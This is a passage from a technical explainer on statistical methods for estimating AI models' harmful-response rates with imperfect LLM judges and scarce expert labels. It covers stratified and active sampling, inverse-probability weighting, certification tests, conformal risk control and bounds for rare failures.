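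They also calculated the ceiling on real data, with the leading models of 2024 as judges. The tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. It was often well below two on MMLU, even when the judge was somewhat better than the evaluated model. Using the judge's probability for each answer raised the multiplier. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

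The limit does not apply when judging a task is substantially easier than doing it. For example, checking whether an agent deleted a protected file may be much easier than completing the agent's assignment. The limit may also not apply when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge, or wants to evaluate a small model that it uses to save money. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model has failures, with ε no greater than 1, the ceiling rises to 2/ε, though the actual gain can be lower. In the running example, a judge that was right 99.5% of the time, with its errors split evenly between misses and false alarms, would have a ceiling of 20 and a multiplier of about 10. Choosing more carefully which responses the experts read can also improve on a plain random sample.

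### Good rankings, small savings

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) ranks machine-translation metrics by how many human ratings they save. Researchers often choose a metric by testing whether it ranks systems in the same order as people do, but that test is a poor guide to savings. In the paper's setting, an evaluator compares two systems on the same sentences. The relevant correlation, measured across sentences, is between the difference in the two translations' human ratings and the difference in their metric scores. The share of human ratings saved is the square of this correlation, averaged over all pairs of systems.

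The table gives some of their results for 14 English–German systems from a 2022 translation competition. The middle column shows how well each metric's average scores for the systems track the average human scores.

| Metric | Correlation across systems | Human ratings saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX XL (MQM 2020) | 0.939 | 15.5% |
| MetricX XXL (DA 2019) | 0.972 | 13.6% |
| COMET-20 | 0.964 | 9.1% |
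| YiSi-1 | 0.897 | 3.8% |
| BLEU | 0.685 | 1.3% |

The first row shows the largest saving from any of the 31 metrics. On English–Russian translations, the largest saving was 13.5%. Gao and colleagues checked their measure by counting how many human ratings an evaluator would need to detect a real difference 80% of the time, with and without each metric. On six datasets, the correlation between the predicted savings and the number of ratings saved ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

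A metric can rank systems well yet save few labels. Rankings depend on averages over many items, where most errors on individual items cancel, but saving labels requires predicting which individual items people will rate highly. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%, and two models give harmful responses 5% and 10% of the time. The judge flags 11% of the first model's responses and 12% of the second's. With 100,000 responses from each model, chance would almost never reverse that order. But the squared correlation between the judge's flags and the expert labels (ρ²) is only 0.02 for the first model and 0.03 for the second, so the judge would save 2% to 3% of the expert labels needed to estimate either failure rate.

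Metric scores correlate even less with human scores when the evaluator compares two systems on the same sentences. In the translation data, the metrics' average correlation with human scores was between 0.27 and 0.43 for single systems, depending on the dataset, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for the difference between two systems' scores. This is probably because metric scores partly reflect how hard each sentence is to translate, and that part cancels out when both systems translate the same sentence. Using the same sentences is still better, because much of the variation in the human ratings cancels out too. On the English–German data, using different sentences for the two systems would have more than doubled the variance of the corrected estimate.

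A metric can replace far more human labelling if an evaluator needs only a ranking and is willing to trust the metric without correction. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) found that several translation metrics had errors close to that of a human evaluation with thousands of judgements per system. However, scoring more sentences would not remove a metric's bias.

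This bias can ruin a ranking if it differs between systems. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that knew the correct answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random. This judge ranked models almost perfectly. GPT-4 was 84% accurate, but it badly distorted the ranking of Claude Sonnet and a series of artificially improved versions of it, because it marked down an improved version for correctly answering a question that GPT-4 got wrong. They also prove that, on questions with two possible answers, the ranking reverses completely if every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does, plus others.

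### Using more information about each item

The 1/(1 − ρ²) ceiling applies to methods that use only the judge's verdict on each item and treat all items alike. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which such methods miss useful information. The predictions rise with the true value for items above the average and fall with it for items below. The two patterns cancel, so the overall correlation is zero and the tuned estimator gives the predictions no weight. Using the predictions only for items above the average, in both the validation sample and the pool, keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces its variance by up to 16%.

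Suppose a judge agrees with human preferences in 68% of comparisons between two chatbots. If people prefer each chatbot equally often and the judge's errors are evenly balanced, the squared correlation between the judge's choices and people's (ρ²) is about 0.13, and the ordinary tuned estimator saves about 13% of the human labels. Xu and Sun's method, filtered PPI, learns from the labelled data where the predictions are useful. Their tests included an evaluation of language models, and they report that filtering substantially reduces the need for expensive labels. It can do so only where the judge's reliability varies in a way that can be learned from the labelled data.

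Zhang, Lyu and colleagues combine several cheap signals, including judge scores, comparisons with other models, the evaluated model's stated confidence and disagreement between judge prompts. They group questions, for example by difficulty, then estimate accuracy separately for each group and let the signals' weights differ between groups. On eight benchmarks they report relative efficiencies of 2.73 to 11.03, far above the savings in translation. By their formula, gains of this size would require the signals to explain at least 63% to 91% of the variance in whether an answer is correct. Their benchmarks include school mathematics and science questions, which a strong judge can often solve. The gains are unlikely to be as large when experts have to decide whether an open-ended response is harmful.

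## Choosing which items get the expensive measurement

The savings calculated so far assume that the experts read a random sample of responses. A developer who already has the judge's labels can instead use them to choose which responses the experts read. This may save many more expert labels, but it can also ruin the correction.

The common mistake is to send the experts only what the judge has flagged. In the running example, the judge flags 7,800 of the 100,000 responses. If the experts read 1,000 of these, they find about 513 harmful ones, and the developer estimates the failure rate as 7.8% × 0.513, or 4%. The true rate is 5%, because the judge missed a fifth of the harmful responses and the experts never see them. The estimate also looks precise, with a standard error of only 0.12 percentage points, and more labels would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. The judge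 would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, since every harmful response in the sample was flagged.

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the reference measurement. Doctors often have good reason to let this happen, since a biopsy is hard to justify for someone with a normal scan. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

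*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Counting only the patients with biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%. The standard correction scales each group up to its full size, so 50 out of 75 becomes about 67 out of 100, and 5 out of 40 becomes 50 out of 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

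This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. A few cases can also change the result a lot, because each missed case among the 40 represents ten patients. With two missed cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with none it would be 100%. A developer can avoid the problem more easily than a doctor, since reading an unflagged response harms nobody, but must plan in advance to label enough unflagged responses.

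*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what labels establish by themselves from what the sampling method adds. If the experts read all 7,800 flagged responses and nothing else, the overall failure rate could be from 4%, if no unflagged response is harmful, to 96.2%, if all unflagged responses are. The labels from a random sample establish even less by themselves. Finding 50 harmful responses among 1,000 is logically compatible with any overall rate from 0.05% to 99.05%. The extreme rates are very improbable only because the developer chose the 1,000 at random.

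### Dividing labels between flagged and unflagged responses

A simple random sample gives every response the same inclusion probability, here 1%. It requires no knowledge of the judge, and the developer can reuse the labels for other questions. But about 922 of the 1,000 labels go to unflagged responses, nearly all of them harmless, and only 78 go to flagged ones, which the experts are about as likely to find harmful as harmless.

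The developer can instead treat the two groups as strata and choose how many random labels each one gets. As in Neyman's household surveys, the estimate weights each group's result by its share of the pool:

estimate = 0.078 × failure rate among flagged + 0.922 × failure rate among unflagged

The variance of this estimate is

(0.078 × s₁)²/m₁ + (0.922 × s₂)²/m₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the expert labels within the flagged and unflagged groups, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labels. About 51% of flagged responses are harmful, so s₁ is the square root of 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.50. About 1.1% of unflagged responses are harmful, so s₂ is 0.104.

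Neyman showed in his 1934 paper that the variance is lowest when each group's number of labels is proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. This rule is called *Neyman allocation*. The products are 0.078 × 0.50 = 0.0390 for the flagged group and 0.922 × 0.104 = 0.0955 for the unflagged group, which add up to 0.1345. The flagged group therefore gets 0.0390/0.1345, or 29%, of the 1,000 labels, which is 290, and the unflagged group gets the other 710. The variance is then the square of the sum divided by the number of labels, 0.1345²/1,000, and the standard error is 0.43 percentage points. Without the judge, the developer would need about 2,600 random labels for the same precision.

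| Labels on flagged | Labels on unflagged | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.0% | 0.12 |
| 900 | 100 | 5.0% | 0.96 |
| 500 | 500 | 5.0% | 0.46 |
| 290 | 710 | 5.0% | 0.43 |
| 78 | 922 | 5.0% | 0.54 |

The exact split matters little near the optimum, and an even split is almost as good. Putting 900 labels on flagged responses gives a larger standard error than ignoring the judge, which gives 0.69. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size (last row) gives a standard error of 0.54, the same as the tuned estimator. Both methods use the difference in failure rates between the two groups.

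A moderation team may already read every flagged response to remove the harmful ones. It could then estimate the overall failure rate by also reading a random sample of unflagged responses. A sample of just 200 would bring the standard error to 0.68 points, about the same as 1,000 random labels, because the flagged group would contribute no uncertainty. But the team would expect to find only about two harmful responses among the 200, so the estimate would be as fragile as the corrected sensitivities that Cronin and Vickers describe.

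### Weighting by inclusion probability

Under Neyman allocation, the labelled sample over-represents flagged responses. A flagged response has a 3.7% chance of being sampled (290/7,800), and an unflagged one has a 0.77% chance (710/92,200). If the experts find 149 harmful responses among the 290 flagged responses and 8 among the 710 unflagged ones, the raw share of harmful responses in the sample is 15.7%, three times the true rate.

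The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, corrects for this by weighting each labelled item by 1/(inclusion probability). Each flagged response in the sample stands for about 27 responses in the pool, and each unflagged one for about 130. The estimated total is 149 × 26.9 + 8 × 129.9, or about 5,050 harmful responses, a failure rate of 5.05%.

The weights work for any set of inclusion probabilities, as long as the developer knows them and none is zero. An item with a probability of 0.02 enters the sample 2% of the time and counts fifty times when it does, so on average it counts once. An item with a probability of zero never enters the sample, so no weight can make up for its absence.

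Statistics about the judge need the same weights. In the sample of 290 and 710, the judge agrees with the experts 85% of the time, compared with 95% in the whole pool. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked its judges on 135 items for each score, taking 15 from each of nine models and spreading them evenly across the judge's output levels. The paper did not weight the results, and it states that they describe the judges' reliability on this sample, not their average agreement over the raw benchmark output. An even spread helps a developer find where a judge fails, but estimating the average agreement would require weighting the results.

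A sample designed for one question is also less efficient for others. If the developer used the same 1,000 labelled responses to estimate something unrelated to the flags, such as the share of responses that contain factual errors, the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 820 randomly chosen responses.

### Relying on the judge's confidence

Neyman's formula requires the standard deviation within each group, which nobody knows before the experts start labelling. The developer can estimate it from an earlier validation sample, a small pilot or the judge's stated confidence. If the judge is overconfident, the last option can make the final estimate less precise. For example, if the judge's scores implied that only 1 in 10,000 unflagged responses was harmful, when the true figure is about 1 in 90, the formula would allocate only about 190 labels to the unflagged group. The standard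 error would then be 0.70 points, no better than with a random sample without the judge.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real data, including 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. It sorted each system's answers into ten strata by automatic score, then compared two ways of dividing the labels among them: in proportion to stratum size, or according to how much variation the scores predicted. The second method reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, but increased it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum were close to 1 and implied almost no variation, so the second method gave that stratum 5 labels instead of 25. The actual variation was much larger, because people had accepted only 77% of those answers.

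Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and a weighted average of the human labels. The best possible linear correction based on the scores then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because stratification and correction mostly use the same information, as they do in the running example. Sampling some strata more heavily than others can reduce the error further, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this helps most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which updates the allocation as labels arrive, advises evaluators to set a minimum number of labels for each stratum and to report how many each received.

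### Selecting individual items

Active selection gives each response its own inclusion probability. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed relying on a model's predictions where it is confident and spending the labels where it is uncertain. Researchers face a similar choice when they decide which components of a model to patch exactly, or which training episodes to audit. In the estimator, a response that the experts read contributes

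judge's score + (expert label − judge's score)/(inclusion probability)

and a response that they do not read contributes only the judge's score. The estimate is the average of these contributions. It is the difference estimator with Horvitz–Thompson weights on the judge's errors.

In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best inclusion probabilities for a given budget. Each item's probability should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, except that items above a threshold of uncertainty all go to the strong rater. This is essentially Neyman allocation applied to single items. In the running example, a judge that gave flagged responses a 51% chance of being harmful and the others 1.1% would lead to the same split of 290 and 710. The method also uses the two raters' costs to decide how many items the judge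 should score in total.

They tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena comparisons. The weak rater was a small Gemma model fine-tuned for the task, and the strong rater was the majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, so the test used no human labels. They set the inclusion probabilities using comparisons between other models. Active selection needed about 40% of the budget that the strong rater alone would have needed to reach a root mean squared error of 5 percentage points.

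Most of this saving probably came from using the weak rater at all. Sending a random share of items to the strong rater, at the best fixed rate, also improved the estimates substantially. Active selection added fairly little beyond that, both here and in a question-answering test with human labels. It added more in an artificial version of the Arena test that kept only the comparisons with the highest and lowest estimated uncertainty. A policy that knew the weak rater's actual errors would often have done much better, which suggests that the main obstacle is predicting where a weak rater will be wrong.

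If inclusion probabilities are very small, a single response can distort the estimate. Suppose the judge gives a response a score of 0.01, the developer sets its inclusion probability at 0.001, and the experts read it and call it harmful. Its contribution is 0.01 + 0.99/0.001, or about 990, which raises the estimated failure rate of the 100,000 responses by almost one percentage point. With a minimum probability of 0.005, the increase would be only 0.2 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that extreme probabilities can make estimates from active selection highly variable, and proposed a more cautious version. When Liu and colleagues adapted this version to their 19 question-answering systems, it beat uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of them, but beat proportional stratification for only four.

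Active testing is a related method that uses a second model, the surrogate, only to choose the items. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used the surrogate to predict the evaluated model's loss on each item, sampled items in proportion to that prediction and reweighted the results. On four text-classification tasks with Llama 2 models, this reduced the estimation error by 32% at the median compared with random sampling. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate was good enough to choose items for a model ten times its size.

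The method failed when a large surrogate chose items from a set of film reviews with many wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews on which the evaluated model had the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabelled. Removing high-loss reviews solved the problem. The likely reason is that both models were confidently right about the mislabelled reviews, so the surrogate gave them low inclusion probabilities. The few that entered the sample would then have had a large apparent loss multiplied by a large weight.

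Written answers have proved harder than classification. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that adapted versions of this method did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. They instead had a small surrogate model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions into five strata by how much its answers disagreed, and used an approximate Neyman formula to divide the labels among the strata. This reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28%. The allocation stays fairly close to proportional sampling because the formula adds a large constant to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. Apart from rounding, no question's inclusion probability is more than 1.7 times another's.

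### Rankings from adaptively collected votes

To use votes efficiently, platforms that rank models by human votes often choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes. In October 2026, the data behind Arena's mathematics leaderboard were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the model in first place. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptively collected votes with a judge's predictions and weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models.

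The weights matter because most rankings give each model a single score, and the difference between two scores is supposed to predict how often one model beats the other. Real preferences do not fit this pattern exactly, so an unweighted ranking depends most on the pairs that the platform compared most often. Two platforms with the same users could therefore produce different rankings, even with unlimited votes.

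Sargent and colleagues simulated 10,000 votes on ten models, using a reward model in place of human voters. The platform chose 90% of its comparisons among the five models currently ahead and the rest at random. They calculated 90% confidence intervals for the differences between models' scores. Without weights, the least reliable interval contained the true difference in only 40% of runs when they used the votes alone, and almost never when they added the judge's predictions. With weights, it contained the true difference in 88% of runs, whether or not they added the predictions.

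Adaptive collection still helped in a separate test, where the platform concentrated on models that could yet be the best. Using only weighted votes, it correctly established which model was best in 52% of runs, compared with 38% when it chose all pairs at random. Adding the judge's predictions raised the 52% to 74%.

When human preferences are noisy, a platform with a judge still has to keep asking people about every pair if it wants its win-rate estimates to improve at the usual rate, in which four times as many votes halve the error. Sargent and colleagues prove that no well-behaved estimate of a pair's win rate can keep improving at that rate if the probability of choosing the pair falls towards zero.

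### Labels that are not independent

All these standard errors assume that each label provides separate information. This is often untrue of data from deployed models, where one user may draw out several harmful responses in the same conversation. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, introduced the term *design effect* in 1965 for the factor by which a sampling method changes the variance, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of equal size it is approximately

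1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups

Suppose the developer draws 100 conversations at random, the experts label ten responses in each, and the correlation between the labels of two responses in the same conversation is 0.2. With a failure rate of 5%, if one response is harmful, any other in that conversation has a 24% chance of being harmful too. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 labels give only as much precision as about 360 independent ones. The standard error of the estimate from expert labels alone rises from 0.69 to 1.15 percentage points.

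Labelling two responses from each of 500 conversations would reduce the design effect to 1.2, and labelling one from each of 1,000 would remove it. If experts spend most of their time reading long conversations, labelling several responses in each may still be worth the little extra time. The developer then has to calculate the standard error from the variation between conversations, because a formula that treats the responses as independent would make the interval too narrow.

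Raters create groups as well, since some experts are stricter than others. If ten experts label 100 responses each, a correlation of only 0.02 between labels from the same expert gives a design effect of almost 3. With fifty experts labelling 20 each, it would be about 1.4. The developer should also assign responses to experts at random. If one strict expert labelled all the flagged responses and a lenient one labelled the rest, nobody could separate the judge's errors from the difference between the two experts.

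## Statistical guarantees and rare failures

A developer often needs more than an estimate. Before releasing a model, they may have to show that its failure rate is below some limit, or set up a filter that lets few harmful responses through. Statistical methods offer a different guarantee for each purpose.

The guarantee of a 95% *confidence interval* applies to the method that produced it. If many developers each drew a fresh validation sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate. The tuned estimator's interval of 3.9% to 6.1% is one such interval, and nothing in the data shows whether it is among the roughly 5% that miss the true rate.

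A *certification test* gives a yes-or-no answer. The developer fixes a limit on the failure rate, and a model whose true rate is at or above that limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The share of certified models that are unacceptable can still be much higher than 5%. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 90 are exactly at the limit and 10 are below it, and the test passes half of the 10. It would certify about 4.5 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, so nearly half of the certified models would be unacceptable.

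*Conformal risk control* sets a threshold, such as the judge score above which a response goes to human review. The method guarantees that the expected error on the next item is at most a chosen limit.

Some guarantees are exact at any sample size, while others are approximations that improve as the sample grows. The difference matters when failures are few. If a validation sample contains no failures, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, as if the sample had proved that failures never happen. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution avoids this.

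Guarantees also differ in what they average over. A model could have a 1% failure rate because it fails on 1% of prompts of every kind, or because it always fails on chemistry questions and these make up 1% of prompts. A guarantee about the overall rate holds in both cases.

### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the Rogan–Gladen correction into a certification test. The developer uses the validation sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), then calculates the flag rate that a model exactly at the limit would produce.

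The model passes if its observed flag rate is below this figure by a safety margin, which is 1.645 standard errors for a 5% chance of false certification. The standard error includes the uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates, so a smaller validation sample makes the test stricter.

In the running example, the judge flags 7.8% of responses. For a limit of 7%, the flag rate at the limit is 7% × 0.80 + 93% × 0.04, or 9.3%. Subtracting the margin of 1.2 percentage points gives a cut-off of 8.1%, so the model passes. For a limit of 6%, the cut-off is 7.4% and the model fails. The table compares the lowest limit that each method could certify from the same data.

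| Method | Lowest limit certified |
| --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues' test | 6.5% |
| Expert labels alone | 6.3% |
| Tuned estimator | 5.9% |
| Judge with exactly known error rates | 5.2% |

The judge makes the test slightly worse than the expert labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive the condition for it to help, when both samples are large:

(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)² > [limit² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/θ + (1 − limit)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

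where θ is the true failure rate. With a limit of 6.5%, the left side is 0.58 in the example and the right side is 1.03. Low failure rates make the condition hard to meet, as they do for the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

The last row of the table shows what Feng and colleagues call the oracle gap. They prove that a test with estimated error rates always misses more good models than one with known error rates. Their experiments on toxic comments and on responses from the model Alpaca-7B agree with this. False certifications stayed within the 5% target, and the test did better than one using human labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than both. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their test shows how the judge errs.

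The paper's theorem is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee the paper describes. It bounds the chance of false certification by 5% plus terms that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size, but it does not say how large those terms are. With 50 harmful responses in the validation sample, 1/√50 is 0.14, so the theorem alone cannot rule out a false-certification rate well above 5%. The paper acknowledges that its normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggests exact binomial bounds for them. It also warns that developers should use separate data to choose among several judges.

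### Judges with bounded error rates

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to close part of the oracle gap with a method that needs only a range for each of the judge's error rates. It finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make all the observed labels most probable, considering only error rates inside the ranges. Without the ranges, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, which is about as precise as the tuned estimator in large samples.

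The method computes the ranges from the validation sample. It starts by treating every sensitivity as equally likely, updates on the labels, and keeps an interval that holds 75% of the resulting probability. It does the same for the false-alarm rate. In the running example, this would restrict sensitivity to about 72–85% and specificity to about 95.2–96.6%.

Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version that fixes each error rate at a single value. If both values were right, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.54 to 0.11 percentage points. But if the developer assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% when the true rate was 4%, the estimated failure rate would be about 3.8% instead of 5%, and more data would not correct this error. Getting the sensitivity wrong by one point would move the estimate by only 0.06 points, because so few responses are harmful.

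With ranges instead of fixed values, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what a developer would gain from 10% more labels. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The theory does not cover ranges drawn from the same labels that the method then fits. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on the error of its estimate, so a developer who needs a certificate would still have to use a test.

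### Controlling the expected error of a threshold

Suppose a developer releases every response whose judge score is below a threshold and sends the rest to human reviewers. The loss for a response is 1 if it is harmful and the filter releases it, and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing the threshold. With n labelled responses and losses between 0 and 1, the developer takes the most permissive threshold that satisfies

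n/(n+1) × observed risk + 1/(n+1) ≤ limit

where the observed risk is the average loss on the labelled responses. With 500 responses and a limit of 2%, this becomes (errors + 1)/501 ≤ 0.02, so the developer can allow at most 9 errors. Ten errors would be exactly 2% of 500, but would break the rule.

The extra 1 stands for the next response, which the rule counts as an error in advance. If the labelled responses and the next one come from the same source in random order, the next response is equally likely to be any of the 501. A threshold that kept the average loss over all 501 within 2% would therefore give the next response an expected loss of at most 2%. The developer cannot calculate that threshold without knowing the next label, but counting the next response as an error gives a threshold at least as strict. The proof holds even for small samples and inaccurate judges. With a poor judge,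 the rule sends more responses to the reviewers.

The argument requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. A loss that also counted harmless responses sent for review would break this requirement, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to methods where adding or removing one sample item barely changes the risk at the chosen threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers a choice among m thresholds using a sample of n items and finds that the risk may exceed the limit by on the order of √(log(m)/n). For 100 thresholds and 500 items, that is about 0.1, far too large for a limit of 2%.

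Even with a suitable loss, the guarantee limits only the expected risk. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new item. A developer has only one validation sample, which may produce a threshold that is too lenient. If the judge's scores have no ties, the true risk in the example would exceed 2% for about 46% of validation samples and 3% for about 7%. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that their own threshold met the 2% limit could allow only 4 errors instead of 9.

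The limit also applies to all responses, including those the filter holds back. If the filter released only half of all responses, up to 4% of those released could be harmful on average.

### Cheap robustness certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies conformal risk control to a case where the reference measurement is a computation. A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every input within a fixed distance of the original. Randomized smoothing, a common way to obtain a certificate, classifies many copies of the input with random noise added. In the paper's main experiment, this took 2,000 runs of the classifier per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate.

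Their proxy runs the classifier on a single noisy copy of an image and accepts the image if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they ran the compute-intensive certificate on a few hundred images and counted an error whenever the proxy accepted an image that the certificate did not. They then applied the conformal rule with a lower limit so that the guarantee would also hold for images altered by an attacker. This method probably overcounts errors, because the certificate also rejects some robust images.

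On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this cut the certification step from 1,950 runs to one, though choosing the label still took 50 runs. The proxy approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the 1,950-run certificate, and its measured error rate was 2.3%, below the 5% limit. Using the 1,950-run certificate as a fallback for images that the proxy rejected raised the approved share to 72%, at an average of 779 runs per image.

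The errors were unevenly spread across classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the reduced limit in one setting was 2.97% and the average error rate was 2.80%. Four classes exceeded the limit, with trucks the highest at 3.46%. Among approved images, the proxy was wrong about 6% of the time overall and 12% of the time for cats and deer. An attacker who could choose the class of image would face a weaker defence than average. Zargarbashi and colleagues mention that a separate threshold for each class would help, but this requires more calibration data.

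The conformal rule also sets a minimum sample size, n. Even with no errors in the sample, 1/(n+1) must be at most the limit, so n must be at least 1/limit − 1. A limit of 2% requires at least 49 items, and a limit of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999. With fewer items, the rule allows only a threshold that approves nothing.

### How many samples before an unsafe output

A prompt that gives a safe response once may give an unsafe one on the thousandth attempt. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict a lower bound for each prompt on the number of attempts until the first unsafe response. The bound holds for 90% of prompts. They train a model to predict these bounds, then calibrate it on other prompts.

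Most calibration prompts produce no unsafe response within any practical number of attempts. The method therefore selects prompts at random with known probabilities, samples responses to each selected prompt up to a preset limit, and weights each result by the inverse of its prompt's selection probability. It chooses these probabilities to keep the average weight low within a fixed budget.

The main test used 99,442 sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic language, and about 30 million completions by a small Llama model. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious, and a simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. An automated classifier supplied all the labels, so the result concerns what that classifier labels as toxic.

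The theorem behind the method holds for finite samples and, unlike basic conformal risk control, with high probability over the calibration data. It subtracts an allowance that grows with the largest weight. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 3 percentage points if no weight exceeds 1, but 18 points if weights can reach 10. The guarantee also holds only on average across prompts, so Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer cannot pick the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold.

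### When experts find no failures

Suppose the experts read n randomly chosen responses and none is harmful. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approximately

3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean labels, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. To show that it is below one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 labels without a single failure. If one failure turns up, the requirement rises to about 474,000. A good model can easily miss this standard. If its true rate were one in 200,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 labels without a failure.

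Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the rule in 1983 and asks how much a clean result should change beliefs about the harm rate. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, is strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.5% over 1%, because it divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it divides those odds by only about 1.3. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore give useful evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

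The rule assumes independent draws from the population that matters, and published results may not meet that assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while others counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. A developer cannot put such counts directly into a formula for independent trials. The paper adds that a 0% reported without a denominator or a rounding rule may not be exactly zero.

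The problem remains when a judge screens the responses first. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 responses, and experts read all of these and find 100 failures. They also read a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged responses and find no failures. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the unflagged responses, or about 300, may still be failures, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. To lower this bound to 30 failures, the experts would have to read about 9,400 unflagged responses without finding one.

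If the developer already knew the judge's sensitivity, the experts could read far fewer responses. A judge with a specificity of 96% would flag about 12,000 of 300,000 harmless responses. If the experts read only those and found no failures, a sensitivity of 80% would imply a failure rate below about one in 80,000. A sensitivity of 10% would raise that bound to one in 10,000. Sensitivity to a rare failure is hard to measure because there are few real examples, and examples that the developer writes may be easier to detect than real ones.

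### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* is the general name for methods, such as stratified and active selection, that sample more often where failures are likely and weight the results to correct for this oversampling.

Suppose a million responses contain 100 failures, and 90 of these are among the 10,000 responses with the highest judge scores. A random sample of 5,000 would contain half a failure on average. If the experts instead read 2,500 of the high-scoring responses and 2,500 of the others, they would expect to find about 22 failures in the first group, enough to estimate that group's total of 90 reasonably well.

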